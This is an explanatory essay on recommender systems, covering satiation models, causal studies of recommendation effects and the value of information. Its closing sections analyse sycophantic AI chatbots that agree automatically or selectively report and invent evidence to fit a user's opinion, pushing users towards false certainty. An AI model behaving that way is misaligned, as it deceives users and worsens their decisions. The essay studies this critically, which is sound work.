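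### When repeats are useful

If a shop stopped recommending anything a customer had already bought, it would no longer advertise a camera to someone who had just bought it, but it would also lose "Buy It Again" and the clicks that feature brought in. The shop could also still recommend a different model of camera, which the customer hasn't bought and doesn't need.

How often people rebuy things depends heavily on the category. *Time-Interval-Aware Disentangled Expert Modeling for Next-Basket Recommendation* (2026) found that customers rebought more than 40% of the grocery items in its data. Beauty, sports and home products had consistently lower repeat rates. Within a category, repeat rates also vary with the length of a customer's purchase history. The average share of repeats among grocery purchases rose from about 3% for customers with short histories to about 8% for those with long ones.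 In beauty, the share stayed low until customers had made more than 40 purchases.

Some recent systems use a language model to weigh the signals in a shopper's purchase history. *Beyond Ranking Accuracy* (2026) instructs the model to consider how regularly, how often, and how recently a shopper buys a product, including whether they have only just bought it. It adds that no single factor always matters most. If a shopper buys a product often but bought it yesterday, the model's score should reflect that conflict.

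### Getting tired of something

People can get tired of a song even though hearing it doesn't use it up. This fall in enjoyment from repeated exposure is called satiation, and the enjoyment recovers with time away.

That makes satiation different from news going out of date. *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (Bai, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for Google Discover, a news and content feed. For example, an early report that Queen Elizabeth II was under medical supervision became useless within hours, when her death was announced. The filter removes such items for everybody, and complaints about stale content fell by 54.9% over two years. A song that one listener has just heard five times may still be fresh to everyone else, and to the same listener next month, so the system should only stop recommending it to that listener for a while.

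Researchers have studied satiation since at least the 1960s, partly because it might explain brand switching that differences in price, design and advertising can't. Marketing researchers call such switching variety seeking, and have often attributed it to a taste for change itself. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2021) shows that satiation can produce the same behaviour in someone with no such taste.

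Their model is a version of the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem about repeated choice named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts and chooses one each turn. Trying a new machine provides information but uses up a turn that could have gone to the best machine so far. In a recommender, each machine, or "arm", is an item or a type of item, a pull is a recommendation, and the payout is how much the user enjoys it.

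In the classic multi-armed bandit problem, each slot machine's average payout never changes, so once the gambler has found the best machine, the best strategy is to play it forever. A music service that followed this strategy would play one song forever.

In a rebounding bandit, each item also has a satiation level, which starts at zero. Leaving out random noise, after an item's first play its level changes at every step as follows:

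new satiation = retention × (old satiation + 1 if the item has just been played)

enjoyment if played = base reward − influence × satiation

The base reward is how much the user enjoys the item when it is fresh. Retention, which is at least 0 and less than 1, determines how much satiation carries over to the next step. Influence determines how much satiation reduces enjoyment.

Suppose a song has a base reward of 3, retention of 0.5 and influence of 3. The first play gives a reward of 3. Satiation then rises to 0.5 × (0 + 1) = 0.5, so the second play gives 3 − 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Satiation next rises to 0.5 × (0.5 + 1) = 0.75, so the third play gives 0.75, and the fourth gives 0.375. If the song keeps repeating, satiation approaches 1 and the reward approaches zero.

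After four plays in a row, a fifth would give only 0.19. If the service played something else for one turn first, the song would give 1.59, rising to 2.30 after two turns and 2.65 after three.

The base reward was 3 throughout, so the listener's taste never changed, only the user state. A recommender that treats ratings as evidence of fixed taste might take the falling scores as a lasting loss of interest and permanently stop recommending the song, when a short break would have been enough.

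With the same base reward but retention of 0.8 and influence of 1.5, the reward declines more slowly but falls further. The first five plays give 3, 1.8, 0.84, 0.07 and −0.54. If silence is worth zero, the listener would prefer it to the fifth play. Each step without a play removes only a fifth of the satiation, so the listener also needs a longer break from this song.

### When to think ahead

A greedy recommender always picks whatever the user would enjoy most right now. Liu and colleagues prove that this is the best strategy if there is no noise and all items have the same base reward, retention and influence.

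With two songs that have the numbers from the first example, the greedy recommender alternates between them because the one it didn't just play is fresher. The first two plays give 3 units of enjoyment each, and the next two give 2.25 each. After that, enjoyment settles at about 2 per play, compared with nearly zero for a single song on repeat. With three songs, it settles at about 2.57.

The reason is that each play of a song makes later plays of it less enjoyable. In the first example, an earlier play reduces the enjoyment of a later one by 1.5 if the two are consecutive, 0.75 if they are two steps apart, and 0.375 if they are three steps apart. Playing the songs in rotation spaces out the repeats as much as possible. Rotation also works whatever the exact retention and influence are, so a recommender doesn't need to estimate them if they are known to be the same for every item.

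Satiation gives another reason for variety, alongside the diminishing returns within a single list. A listener who likes two songs equally and doesn't value change for its own sake still does best by alternating them.

When items differ, greedy choices can be a mistake. Liu and colleagues mention that someone might happily eat tacos two days in a row but need time to recover from a steakhouse. They also give a general formula for a case where greedy choices fail. Here is a small version with three dinners. A favourite restaurant is worth 1.75 when fresh, with retention of 0.5 and influence of 1, and an alternative is worth 1.

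| Dinners | First | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite, favourite, favourite | 1.75 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Favourite, alternative, favourite | 1.75 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 4.25 |

The greedy choice on the second evening is the favourite, because it is worth 1.25 and the alternative is worth 1. But going there makes the third dinner worse. Accepting a slightly worse second dinner is better, because it gives the enjoyment of the favourite time to recover.

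The best plan soon becomes hard to find, because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of steps. In an experiment with five items and 30 steps, the best full plan took 1,610 seconds to compute. Planning up to 15 steps at a time took no more than two seconds and gave a similar total, so a recommender may only need to plan a short way ahead.

### Learning how fast people get bored

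A real recommender has to estimate each person's retention and influence. Liu and colleagues do this by playing each item many times in a row and fitting the satiation equations to the results. They then use the estimates to plan. In simulations, the estimates improved with more data, as expected.

A real listener would probably hate the first stage, because it works by deliberately boring them. The stage's length grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the total number of recommendations, so it would take up more than 50 in a run of 400.

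Hwang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics*, avoid a long stage like this in a related model. Their recommender plans a block of recommendations, then uses the results to update its estimates before planning the next block. It favours blocks that could turn out very well given the uncertainty in its estimates, so it learns while recommending things the user is likely to enjoy.

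They measure success by regret, the difference between the total reward of the best fixed plan and what the recommender achieves. The previous method's regret bound for their model grew with the two-thirds power of the number of steps, and theirs grows with the square root. If the run becomes eight times as long, the old bound becomes about four times as large and the new one about 2.8 times as large, ignoring smaller factors.

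Their model also lets one recommendation affect the rewards of related items. Rebounding bandits can't do this, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They give the example of a diner who gets sick of one pizzeria and would probably avoid another too. The 2021 model would still treat the second pizzeria as completely fresh. Amazon's model has the same gap, since buying one detergent doesn't affect the score of another.

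Both models are mainly mathematical, and a better guarantee is useful only if people behave as the equations assume. Repetition doesn't always reduce enjoyment. *Ads that Stick* (2025), which studies how to schedule advertisements, cites research in which a product became more attractive the more often people saw it, and field experiments in which the spacing of advertisements strongly affected both memory and satiation. Liu and colleagues leave brand loyalty, where enjoyment grows with repetition, for future work.

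### Testing satiation on comic readers

Several of the same researchers later tested whether people's preferences stay fixed while they use a recommender. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, recruited US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Each participant read 50 short comics and rated each from 1 to 9. The comics came from five series: a family comic, an office comic, a gag comic, and two political cartoons, one conservative and one liberal. Of the 360 people who finished, 316 passed the attention checks.

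The main comparison was between two groups who read the same comics in different orders. A group of 40 rotated through the five series one comic at a time, while a group of 38 read all ten comics from one series before starting the next. If preferences were fixed, each series should have received about the same average rating in both groups.

The table shows the average rating in rotation minus the average rating in blocks. A positive number means people liked the series better in rotation. Heavy readers are participants who read comics every day, and light readers are the rest.

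| Series | Everyone | Heavy readers | Light readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 0.29 | −0.39 | 0.78 |
| Gag | 0.13 | −0.56 | 0.64 |
| Political (conservative) | 0.45 | −0.69 | 1.27 |
| Office | 0.05 | −0.65 | 0.55 |
| Political (liberal) | 0.57 | −0.66 | 1.48 |

The differences for the family comic and the two political cartoons were statistically significant at a 10% threshold, adjusted for testing five series at once. At the usual 5% threshold with the same adjustment, only the differences for the political cartoons would be significant.

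The light readers behaved roughly as the satiation model predicts. They preferred rotation for every series, and for all but the family series, the gap tended to widen as they read more. The heavy readers always preferred blocks. Perhaps they enjoyed getting into a series, or tired of comics more slowly, although slower satiation alone could only shrink the benefit of rotation, not reverse it. The groups were also small, with 16 to 23 people in each combination of reader type and order.

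The study gives decent evidence that order matters, but it doesn't establish satiation as the cause. Reading 50 comics in half an hour is tiring by itself. In the block order, everyone was already tired when they reached the last series, whereas rotation spread each series across the session. Liu and colleagues list this kind of boredom among the study's limitations, along with differences in quality between comics in the same series.

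Another part of the study suggests that satiation was fairly mild. A further 39 participants used a method called explore-then-commit, which showed them six comics to sample the five series, then 44 more from whichever series had scored best. They gave the 50 comics an average total of 324 points, the highest of the seven groups, compared with 317 for the rotation group and 302 for the block group. If the explore-then-commit group had got bored as quickly as the listener in the song example, their ratings should have fallen sharply.

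These totals varied widely between people, and Liu and colleagues call this part of the study exploratory. The explore-then-commit group also had the advantage of reading mostly their favourite series, and each comic in it was new to them, unlike a song on repeat. Still, for these readers, reading more of a favourite series seems to have made up for any boredom it caused.

It isn't clear who benefits most from variety, either. In the comics study, less frequent readers benefited most, but the tentative finding by Ayiku and colleagues that users with short histories saturate first suggests the opposite. Neither result is reliable enough to decide how much variety to give a new user.

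The comics study also didn't test recovery directly. A direct test would have people read one series until their ratings fell, give them breaks of different lengths, and then show them more of the same series. Without such a test, a recommender may be able to detect boredom, but its designers have to guess how long it should wait before recommending the series again.

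## Recommendations that change nothing the user would have done

A listener who loves a band and isn't tired of it may still not need a recommendation for its new album, because they were going to play the album that evening anyway. Recommending bananas to a supermarket shopper who would have bought them regardless has the same problem. The value of a recommendation in these cases depends on its incremental effect, which is the difference it makes to behaviour compared with no recommendation.

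A click on a recommendation doesn't show whether the user would have found the item anyway. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) describes a shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and then clicks on a recommended winter hat. A simple count of clicks would credit the recommender with that visit. But people who want gloves often want other winter clothes too, and this shopper might have searched for a hat anyway. Such overlaps are common because Amazon bases its "Customers who bought this also bought" links on products that the same people tend to buy.

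In 2008 Anand Bodapati proposed choosing recommendations by how much they change the probability of a purchase, when much of the research aimed for a high probability. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Product | Chance of buying without a prompt | Chance with a prompt | Purchases per 1,000 prompted shoppers | Extra purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bananas | 90% | 90% | 900 | 0 |
| Capers | 1% | 4% | 40 | 30 |

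Judged by purchases, the banana prompt wins by 900 to 40. Bodapati's rule picks the capers, even though 96% of shoppers don't buy any.

The rule also covers the case of the garage band's biggest fan, which the correction for popularity didn't cover, because recommending a record the fan already owns doesn't change the chance that they buy it.

Extra purchases aren't quite the same as marginal value. A prompt can lead someone to buy capers they never open, while a prompt for bananas a shopper would have bought anyway can save them a walk across the shop. The rule is also hard to apply, because a shop can't observe what the same shopper would buy both with and without the prompt.

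### Sudden crowds on Amazon

The most reliable way to learn what people would have done without recommendations is to hide them from a random group. Sharma and colleagues didn't run Amazon's site, so they looked for events that had a similar effect. They used the browsing logs of 2.1 million people who had installed Microsoft's Bing toolbar and agreed to share their history. Over nine months in 2013 and 2014, these people made 23.4 million visits to Amazon product pages. Codes in the web addresses showed how they had reached each page, and about 30% of the visits came through recommendations.

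Some of those clicks were causal, meaning the visitor wouldn't have reached the page without the link. Others were what Sharma and colleagues call convenience clicks, where the link was just an easier route to a page the visitor would have found anyway. The logs don't show which clicks were causal.

To separate the effect of a recommendation from existing demand, the researchers used an instrumental variable, which here means something that changes how many people see a recommendation without changing how many already want the recommended product. Their instrument was a sudden jump in visits to one product.

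Not every jump in visits to a product's page was suitable. When the writer George Saunders appeared on the television show *The Colbert Report*, many people visited the Amazon page for *Tenth of December*, which recommended his other books. Some of them may have become curious about those books too and would have searched for them without the recommendations. So the researchers needed jumps during which direct traffic to the recommended products, from searching and browsing, stayed steady.

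Suppose a page for gloves normally gets 100 visits a day, and 12 of those visitors click through to a hat. With these invented numbers, the method works as follows:

1. A blog post sends 1,000 extra visitors to the gloves in one day.
2. The number of people who reach the hat directly stays the same. This suggests that no more people than usual were already looking for the hat, so there should be no extra convenience clicks.
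3. Clicks from the gloves to the hat rise by 30. The causal click rate is therefore 30 ÷ 1,000, or 3%.
4. On an ordinary day, 3% of 100 visits would give 3 causal clicks. The page actually gets 12, so the other 9 were probably for convenience.

Sharma and colleagues found 4,774 jumps across 4,126 products in which visits rose to more than five times their usual level. They kept the 4,314 jumps where direct traffic to the recommended products varied by at most 30% of the jump's size. The causal click rate was about 3%, and about 25% of ordinary recommendation clicks were causal. They conclude that at least 75% of the clicks would likely have happened anyway.

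They say "at least" because the fourth step assumes that the link could sway every ordinary visitor, when some would have looked at the hat anyway. But the step also assumes that people who arrive in a sudden crowd respond to links much as ordinary visitors do. If the blog's readers only glance at the gloves and leave, 3% is too low and the true causal share is higher. The researchers checked for some such differences. Leaving out the Christmas season or visits from bargain sites barely changed the result, but the crowds included more people with a strong interest in the type of product.

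Requiring steady traffic also favours recommended products that few people want, which lowers the estimate. The products with jumps were more popular than average, and ebooks were overrepresented among them. The study covers only one type of link, which Amazon didn't personalise, and it counts page views because the toolbar couldn't identify purchases. So the 75% is decent evidence that most clicks on these links were for convenience, but it isn't a general figure for recommenders.

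If a quarter of all Amazon's recommendation traffic was causal, recommendations caused about 8% of page views. Sharma and colleagues compare this estimate with a 2012 randomised test by Belluf and colleagues on a Latin American shopping site, which gave recommendations to only some of its 600,000 users. Recommendations raised page views per user by 5–9%, which lends the estimate some support.

### Hiding the links at random

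*Measuring the Value of Recommendation Links on Product Demand* (Kumar and Hosanagar, 2018) reports a larger experiment that also measured sales. For nine weeks in 2015, a US fashion retailer randomly showed or hid the recommendation links on its product pages. The links led to up to four similar products, such as other women's tops on the page for a top. The experiment covered 869,764 site visits, split almost equally between the two versions.

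| Average | Links hidden | Links shown |
|---|---|---|
| Later views of recommended products, per product page view | 0.176 | 0.267 |
| Spending on recommended products, per product page view | $0.482 | $0.565 |
| Spending on the product itself, per page view | $1.825 | $1.667 |
| Page views per product per day | 0.620 | 0.714 |

Hiding the links reduced views of the products they would have shown by only about a third, and spending on those products by about 15%. People could still find them by searching, browsing the category or recognising a designer. If the shop had credited the links with all $0.565, it would have overstated their effect on this spending nearly sevenfold.

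The links did increase sales, though. After adjusting for differences between products and days, Kumar and Hosanagar found that the links raised page views by 7.5%. Per page view, sales of the product itself fell by 1.9% and sales of the recommended alternatives rose by 9%. Together, the average product and its alternatives brought in about 11% more, or $1.59 a day compared with $1.43. Sales of other products didn't change significantly.

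The 11% probably overstates the gain for the whole shop. A top that someone buys through a link counts twice, once as a sale of that top and again as a sale of a recommended alternative. Each product's own sales rose by only about 5%, from $1.13 to $1.19 a day. Pages for the best-connected quarter of products in the network of links gained $0.62 a day, while those for the worst-connected quarter gained nothing.

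A link can also help someone who would have bought something anyway. Wan, Kumar and Li (2023), in *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search Products?*, report that shoppers who saw links bought products that were cheaper, suited their tastes better, or both. Each extra view of a recommended product also replaced about 0.65 category-page views and 0.12 search-page views.

The evidence on price is stronger than the evidence on taste. Wan and colleagues measured how well a product suited a shopper by the same scores the recommender used to choose the links. Shoppers who followed the links were therefore likely to end up with high-scoring products whether or not those products suited them better.

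### Showing people what they have already seen

People forget products they have seen but not bought, so a repeated recommendation might remind someone of a dress they would otherwise have missed. Advertisers call this retargeting.

*Retargeted versus Generic Product Recommendations*, by Wan, Kumar and Li, covers 47,697 people who visited a US clothing and homeware site more than once during a nine-week experiment. Half saw recommendation links and half didn't. The retailer's description, the recommendation software and the experimental design match those in the other two papers, so the three papers probably draw on the same experiment and shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

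Wan and colleagues treated shoppers as close to a decision once they had put something from a product category in their cart. Before that point, links to unfamiliar products raised sales of those products by about 60%. Afterwards, these links had no measurable effect, but links to products the shopper had already viewed raised sales by about 28%, from 0.0018 to 0.0023 per product per day.

The reminders may not have caused this increase. Shoppers were no more likely to buy an already-viewed product on a given occasion when its link appeared. Sales rose because people with links looked at more pages, which gave each product more chances to appear. The links had probably also led them to view more products on earlier visits, so the already-viewed products in the two groups weren't really comparable.

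A second experiment dealt with part of this problem. Wan and colleagues built a shop selling women's tops and recruited American women on Mechanical Turk to browse it. When the participants returned three to seven days later, some saw no links. For the rest, each page had a link either to a randomly chosen top they had viewed the first time or to a new one that an algorithm picked as similar. Four participants won $100 each, and any winner who had chosen a top received it plus the rest in cash, so choosing a top meant giving up some of the money.

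Of the 768 participants in the analysis, 572 had put something in their cart on the first visit. In this group, links to tops they had already seen led to about 0.54 more sales per top than links to new ones. Among the other 196, links to new tops did better. The comparison between the two kinds of link is fairly convincing because the site chose between them at random. The comparison with no links is harder to interpret because the sales figures are totals and more than twice as many participants saw links as didn't.

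So a repeated recommendation can probably cause a purchase when someone is close to choosing. The experiment doesn't show whether the same person would have come back for that top a week later without the reminder.

### Obvious recommendations and trust

Konstan and Terveen suggest that even a recommendation as obvious as Riedl's supermarket sign can be useful early on, because it may persuade a new user that the system can predict what they like. Someone who sees three of their favourite films in a list may be more willing to try a fourth film they have never heard of. Recommending the favourites would then change nothing by itself but would increase the effect of later recommendations.

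Konstan and Terveen offer no data for this suggestion. A film service could test it by randomly giving some new users a few familiar favourites among their first recommendations, and giving others only unfamiliar films. A month later, it would recommend the same kinds of unfamiliar films to a random part of each group and withhold those recommendations from the rest. If the suggestion is right, the later recommendations should make a bigger difference to the people who started with favourites.

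People click on favourites anyway, so counting clicks in the first week wouldn't be enough. The test would also need a group that started with famous films outside their tastes. Otherwise, any benefit might come from seeing well-known titles rather than from feeling understood.

### Training recommenders for incremental effect

Some companies now build models that estimate what users would do without a recommendation. Spotify withholds a small share of its recommendations at random in routine experiments. In *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models*, Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026) used this data to train a model with two outputs. One estimates the chance that a user will play something if Spotify recommends it, and the other estimates the chance that they will play it without the recommendation.

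The two outputs cover different lengths of time, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give Bodapati's measure. Spotify credits a recommendation only with plays in the next few minutes or hours, but counts plays without a recommendation over two days. If the chance of a play were 10% with a recommendation and 15% without, the recommendation would appear to put people off, though the gap might only reflect the extra time.

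The researchers therefore used two cut-offs. Spotify recommends an album only if the user's chance of playing it is high enough with the recommendation and low enough without it. This rule is cruder than Bodapati's because it can exclude someone who is fairly likely to play the album anyway but would be much more likely to if it were recommended.

In a two-week test on millions of users, the cut-off for people likely to listen anyway reduced the number of recommendations by 7.1%. Neither the 0.37% fall in listening to recommended content nor any change in measures of listener satisfaction was statistically significant. The benefit was therefore space on the home screen that Spotify could use for something else.

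Vlontzos and colleagues' results don't support their inference that about 93% of the original recommendations were already incremental. They set the cut-offs partly to meet a target for reducing recommendations, and a stricter target would have removed more. Many of the remaining recommendations presumably led to no listening, so they changed nothing either.

LinkedIn has tried a more direct version for marketing in its feed. Wei, Bencina and colleagues (2026), in *From Prediction to Incrementality*, describe a system that estimates each member's response with and without a promotion, then allocates promotions by the difference, subject to limits such as how many each person can see. It also tries some uncertain options to learn from them. In a live test, the company's main measure of long-term value rose by 7.2%, a result only just significant at the usual 5% level (*p* = 0.041). The test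 compared the whole system with the old one, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from targeting incremental effect.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much viewing Netflix's recommender adds, using a model of viewing choices fitted to data from about two million US users. The model predicts that recommending the same popular titles to everyone would reduce engagement, measured by whether people watch anything on a given day, by 12%. Returning to the kind of algorithm Netflix used a decade earlier would reduce it by 4%. These are simulations, but the model's predictions of how viewing shifts between titles agreed well with a separate randomised experiment (correlation 0.86).

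Zielnicki and colleagues also compared a user who gets a recommendation for a title with an average user who doesn't. The first is much more likely to watch it, but 51.3% of the gap exists because that user was already more likely to choose the title. Another 6.8% is the effect the recommendation would have on an average user. The remaining 41.9% comes from targeting, because Netflix recommends the title to people on whom the recommendation has a larger effect. So the recommendation doesn't cause about half of the gap. They make no precise claim about how much better off viewers are.

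Targeting helped most with moderately popular titles that appeal to a large but specific group. It helped less with very niche titles and with broadly appealing ones, which users are more likely to choose without a recommendation. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports a compatible result from a Netflix experiment, in which better recommendations increased viewing and shifted it away from the biggest hits.

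## What an answer is worth to someone who already holds a belief

We can judge an answer, like a recommendation, by what it changes, and in particular by how much it improves a decision. The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from receiving a message before deciding:

value of information = [sum over possible messages of P(message) × expected value of the best choice after that message] − expected value of the best choice with no message

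The formula averages over all the messages that might arrive, because a person has to decide whether to ask before knowing the answer. Following Ronald Howard's work in the 1960s, decision analysts often express the result as the most someone should pay for the message. This result is the marginal value V from the introduction, with the message as the item and the person's beliefs as part of the user state.

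For a rational person, a free message never has negative value on average. The basic reason is that they can still make the choice they would have made without it. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms sets out I. J. Good's 1967 proof of this and reports that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s.

### One bet and four assistants

Suppose a user is 70% sure of some claim X, and X is true in 70 out of 100 such cases. They must bet on X or not-X, and they win $1 if they are right and nothing if they are wrong. Without help, they bet on X and win 70 times in 100.

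Before betting, they ask an AI assistant that ignores their opinion and is right 90% of the time. In the 70 cases where X is true, it answers "yes" 63 times. In the 30 where X is false, it answers "yes" 3 times. So X is true in 63 of the 66 cases where the answer is "yes", or about 95%. The answer is "no" in the other 34 cases, and X is true in 7 of those, or about 21%.

Bayes' rule gives the same results in one step:

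odds after the answer = odds before × (chance of that answer if X is true ÷ chance of that answer if X is false)

A belief of 70% means odds of 7 to 3. A "yes" is nine times as likely if X is true, so the odds rise to 21 to 1, which is 95%. A "no" is nine times as likely if X is false, so the odds fall to 7 to 27, which is 21%. The user bets on X after a "yes" and against it after a "no", and wins 90 times in 100 instead of 70, so the assistant is worth 20 cents per bet.

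Suppose a user is 70% confident that X is true and asks an assistant that always agrees with them. The assistant will answer "yes" whether or not X is true, so the user learns nothing from the answer and stays at 70%.

Another assistant agrees automatically half the time and gives its independent answer the other half, and the user can't tell which is which. A "yes" raises the user's belief only to 80%. A "no" is always an independent answer, so it is as informative as before, but it comes half as often.

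The last assistant is independent but right only 65% of the time. A "yes" raises the user's belief in X to 81%, and a "no" lowers it to 56%. X is the better bet either way, so the answer doesn't change what the user bets on.

| Assistant | Belief in X after "yes" | Belief in X after "no" | Correct bets in 100 | Value per bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, right 90% of the time | 95% | 21% | 90 | $0.20 |
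| Always agrees | 70% | (never happens) | 70 | $0 |
| Agrees automatically half the time | 80% | 21% | 80 | $0.10 |
| Independent, right 65% of the time | 81% | 56% | 70 | $0 |

These values depend on how sure the user already is about X. The 65% assistant would be worth 15 cents to someone with no idea whether X is true, and the 90% assistant would be worth nothing to someone who was already justifiably 95% sure.

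### When agreement is useful

Skyrms explains that a message with two possible results has zero value only if both results lead to the same choice or the person already knows which one is coming. The 65% assistant is worthless here because both of its possible answers lead to the same choice. The assistant that always agrees is worthless because its agreement was certain in advance, not simply because it agreed.

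In this bet, though, the answer can help only if it disagrees with the user, because after a "yes" they bet on X, as they would have anyway. Confirmation matters when the right choice depends on how sure someone is, as with a second opinion before an operation.

Suppose the user can also make a risky bet that pays $3 if X is true and loses $10 if it is false. At 70% confidence, the risky bet loses 90 cents on average, so the ordinary one is better. At about 95%, the risky bet earns about $2.41 on average, compared with 95 cents for the ordinary bet. A "yes" from the 90% assistant is now worth about $1.45.

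We can compare two sources without knowing what decision someone faces. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) calls one source more informative than another if it allows results at least as good for every decision. This holds whenever someone could imitate the second source by adding random noise to the first. Blackwell also proved the converse for questions with two possible states, such as X and not-X, and returned to the general case in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953).

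Automatic agreement is noise of this kind. Anyone with the 90% assistant could imitate the half-automatic one by replacing a random half of its answers with "yes". So if users understand what they are getting, automatic agreement can't improve any of their decisions, and it makes many of them worse.

Some sources can't be ranked overall, because which one is better depends on the decision. The half-automatic assistant is better than the 65% one for the $1 bet. But if a user will act only when at least 81% sure of X, a "yes" from the 65% assistant makes them sure enough, while a "yes" from the half-automatic one leaves them just short.

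### Mistaking automatic agreement for a second opinion

So far the user has known what kind of assistant they have. Now suppose they have the assistant that always agrees, but think it is the independent one that is right 90% of the time. They hear "yes" and become 95% sure, although X is still true only 70% of the time.

With the $1 bet, this does no harm. If the risky bet is available, they take it, expecting to make $2.41. They lose 90 cents on average, whereas the ordinary bet would have earned them 70 cents, so the answer leaves them $1.60 worse off.

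Good's theorem doesn't rule this out because it assumes that people know they will draw the right conclusions from what they hear. That assumption fails in Skyrms's example of a prisoner who is about to get a "mindworm" that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment finds. A more ordinary example is someone who trusts an agreeable assistant too much.

Overconfidence also weakens later corrections. Suppose the misled user then asks a second source that really is independent and right 90% of the time, and it answers "no". Someone at 70% would drop to 21% and change their bet. The misled user starts from 95%, so the "no" only cancels the automatic "yes" and takes them back to 70%, and they still bet on X. Because they bet on X whichever answer the second source gives, they win 70 bets in 100, when following that source would have won them 90.

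A useless answer can make the user's next decision worse, whereas a useless recommendation mostly wastes space that something better could have used. A second copy of the "White Album" is a waste of money, but it is still a good record. An answer that matches a belief may be false, as the always-agreeing assistant's is in 30 cases out of 100, and the user may have no way of noticing.

### Bayesian models of flattered users

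Two papers from February 2026 model what happens when this continues over many rounds. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) considers a user who tells a chatbot their current hypothesis and gets back an example. A sycophantic chatbot draws the example from what the world would look like if the hypothesis were true, whereas an unbiased one would draw it from the actual world. The user treats the example as fresh evidence and updates by Bayes' rule.

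Batista and Griffiths prove that these exchanges leave users' average belief unchanged. Individual users still become more and more certain. Suppose 100 people start out 70% sure of X, and each round they state X or not-X with a probability equal to their current confidence in it. About 70 will end up nearly certain of X and about 30 nearly certain of not-X, regardless of which is true.

They tested the idea on 557 people with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which in this version was "all even numbers". Over three rounds they stated a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and got another example from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. Someone who guessed "goes up by two" might see 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule.

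| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm every guess. Deliberate contradiction didn't help significantly more than confirmation. Random examples, chosen without regard to the guess, helped most, which fits the idea that independence matters more than disagreement. But the random group also lost the most participants before the final confidence rating (16%, compared with 2% in the confirming group). Guessing a number rule is also very different from questioning a political or medical belief.

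Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated longer conversations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. The user starts undecided about a true claim and states an opinion each round. The chatbot sees two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth, and reports on one of them. In some fraction of rounds, it reports whatever best supports the user's stated opinion, making it up if necessary. Otherwise it picks one piece at random and reports it honestly.

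They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened half the time with one that was sycophantic in every round, since the user only ever heard their own first opinion back. Even sycophancy in one round out of ten raised the rate significantly.

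Stopping the chatbot from making things up reduced the problem but didn't remove it. If the user voices the false opinion, an impartial chatbot reports evidence for it 40% of the time. A sycophantic but truthful one can do so whenever at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports it, which is 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), so most of the true evidence the user hears supports the false opinion.

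Chandra and colleagues also gave the simulated user full knowledge of the chatbot's strategy, except for how often it was sycophantic. These informed users were misled much less often, but still significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of rounds were sycophantic. The rate fell once about 60% of rounds were sycophantic, because such constant agreement is easy to detect. Informed users found selective truths harder to detect than invented claims.

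The paper's title overstates the problem. The users who often went wrong were ideal reasoners with a false belief about their source. Informed users must go wrong rarely. Someone who starts undecided and understands the chatbot this well can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about one in 99 conversations, averaged over the possible levels of sycophancy. Good's theorem also applies to informed users, so on average the chatbot's answers are no worse for their decisions than no answers. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a small increase would affect many people when so many use chatbots.

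It is unclear how many real users count as informed. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found experimentally that people changed their beliefs by similar amounts in response to AI recommendations whether or not they had been told much about how the AI produced them. So a warning label may not be enough to turn a trusting user into an informed one.

### Reassurance

People also want answers that make them feel better. A passenger on a plane in bad weather can't do anything about the flight, so information about its safety can't improve any decision, but they may still be glad to hear that turbulence is rarely dangerous. Bénabou's *Groupthink* models people whose expectations affect how they feel in this way, and who may therefore deny bad news. In the model, denial spreads through a group when it harms the other members and is self-limiting when it benefits them.

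We can include peace of mind in U, the measure of how well off the user is, but this strengthens the case for automatic agreement less than it might seem to. If a user updates correctly, their average belief after an answer must equal their belief before it. The 90% assistant raises the user's belief to 95% in 66 of 100 cases and lowers it to 21% in the other 34, which averages to the original 70%. It can't reassure some users about X without alarming others. An assistant that always agrees can make everyone more confident only if they misunderstand what it is doing.

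This argument doesn't apply to comfort that works without changing a belief, such as acknowledging that someone has had a miserable week. Batista and Griffiths also point out that in creative work, matching what the user has in mind is often correct.

### Why sources that agree look more accurate

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) shows that someone who only wants the truth can end up favouring sources that agree with them. People might also favour such sources because they enjoy being told they are right.

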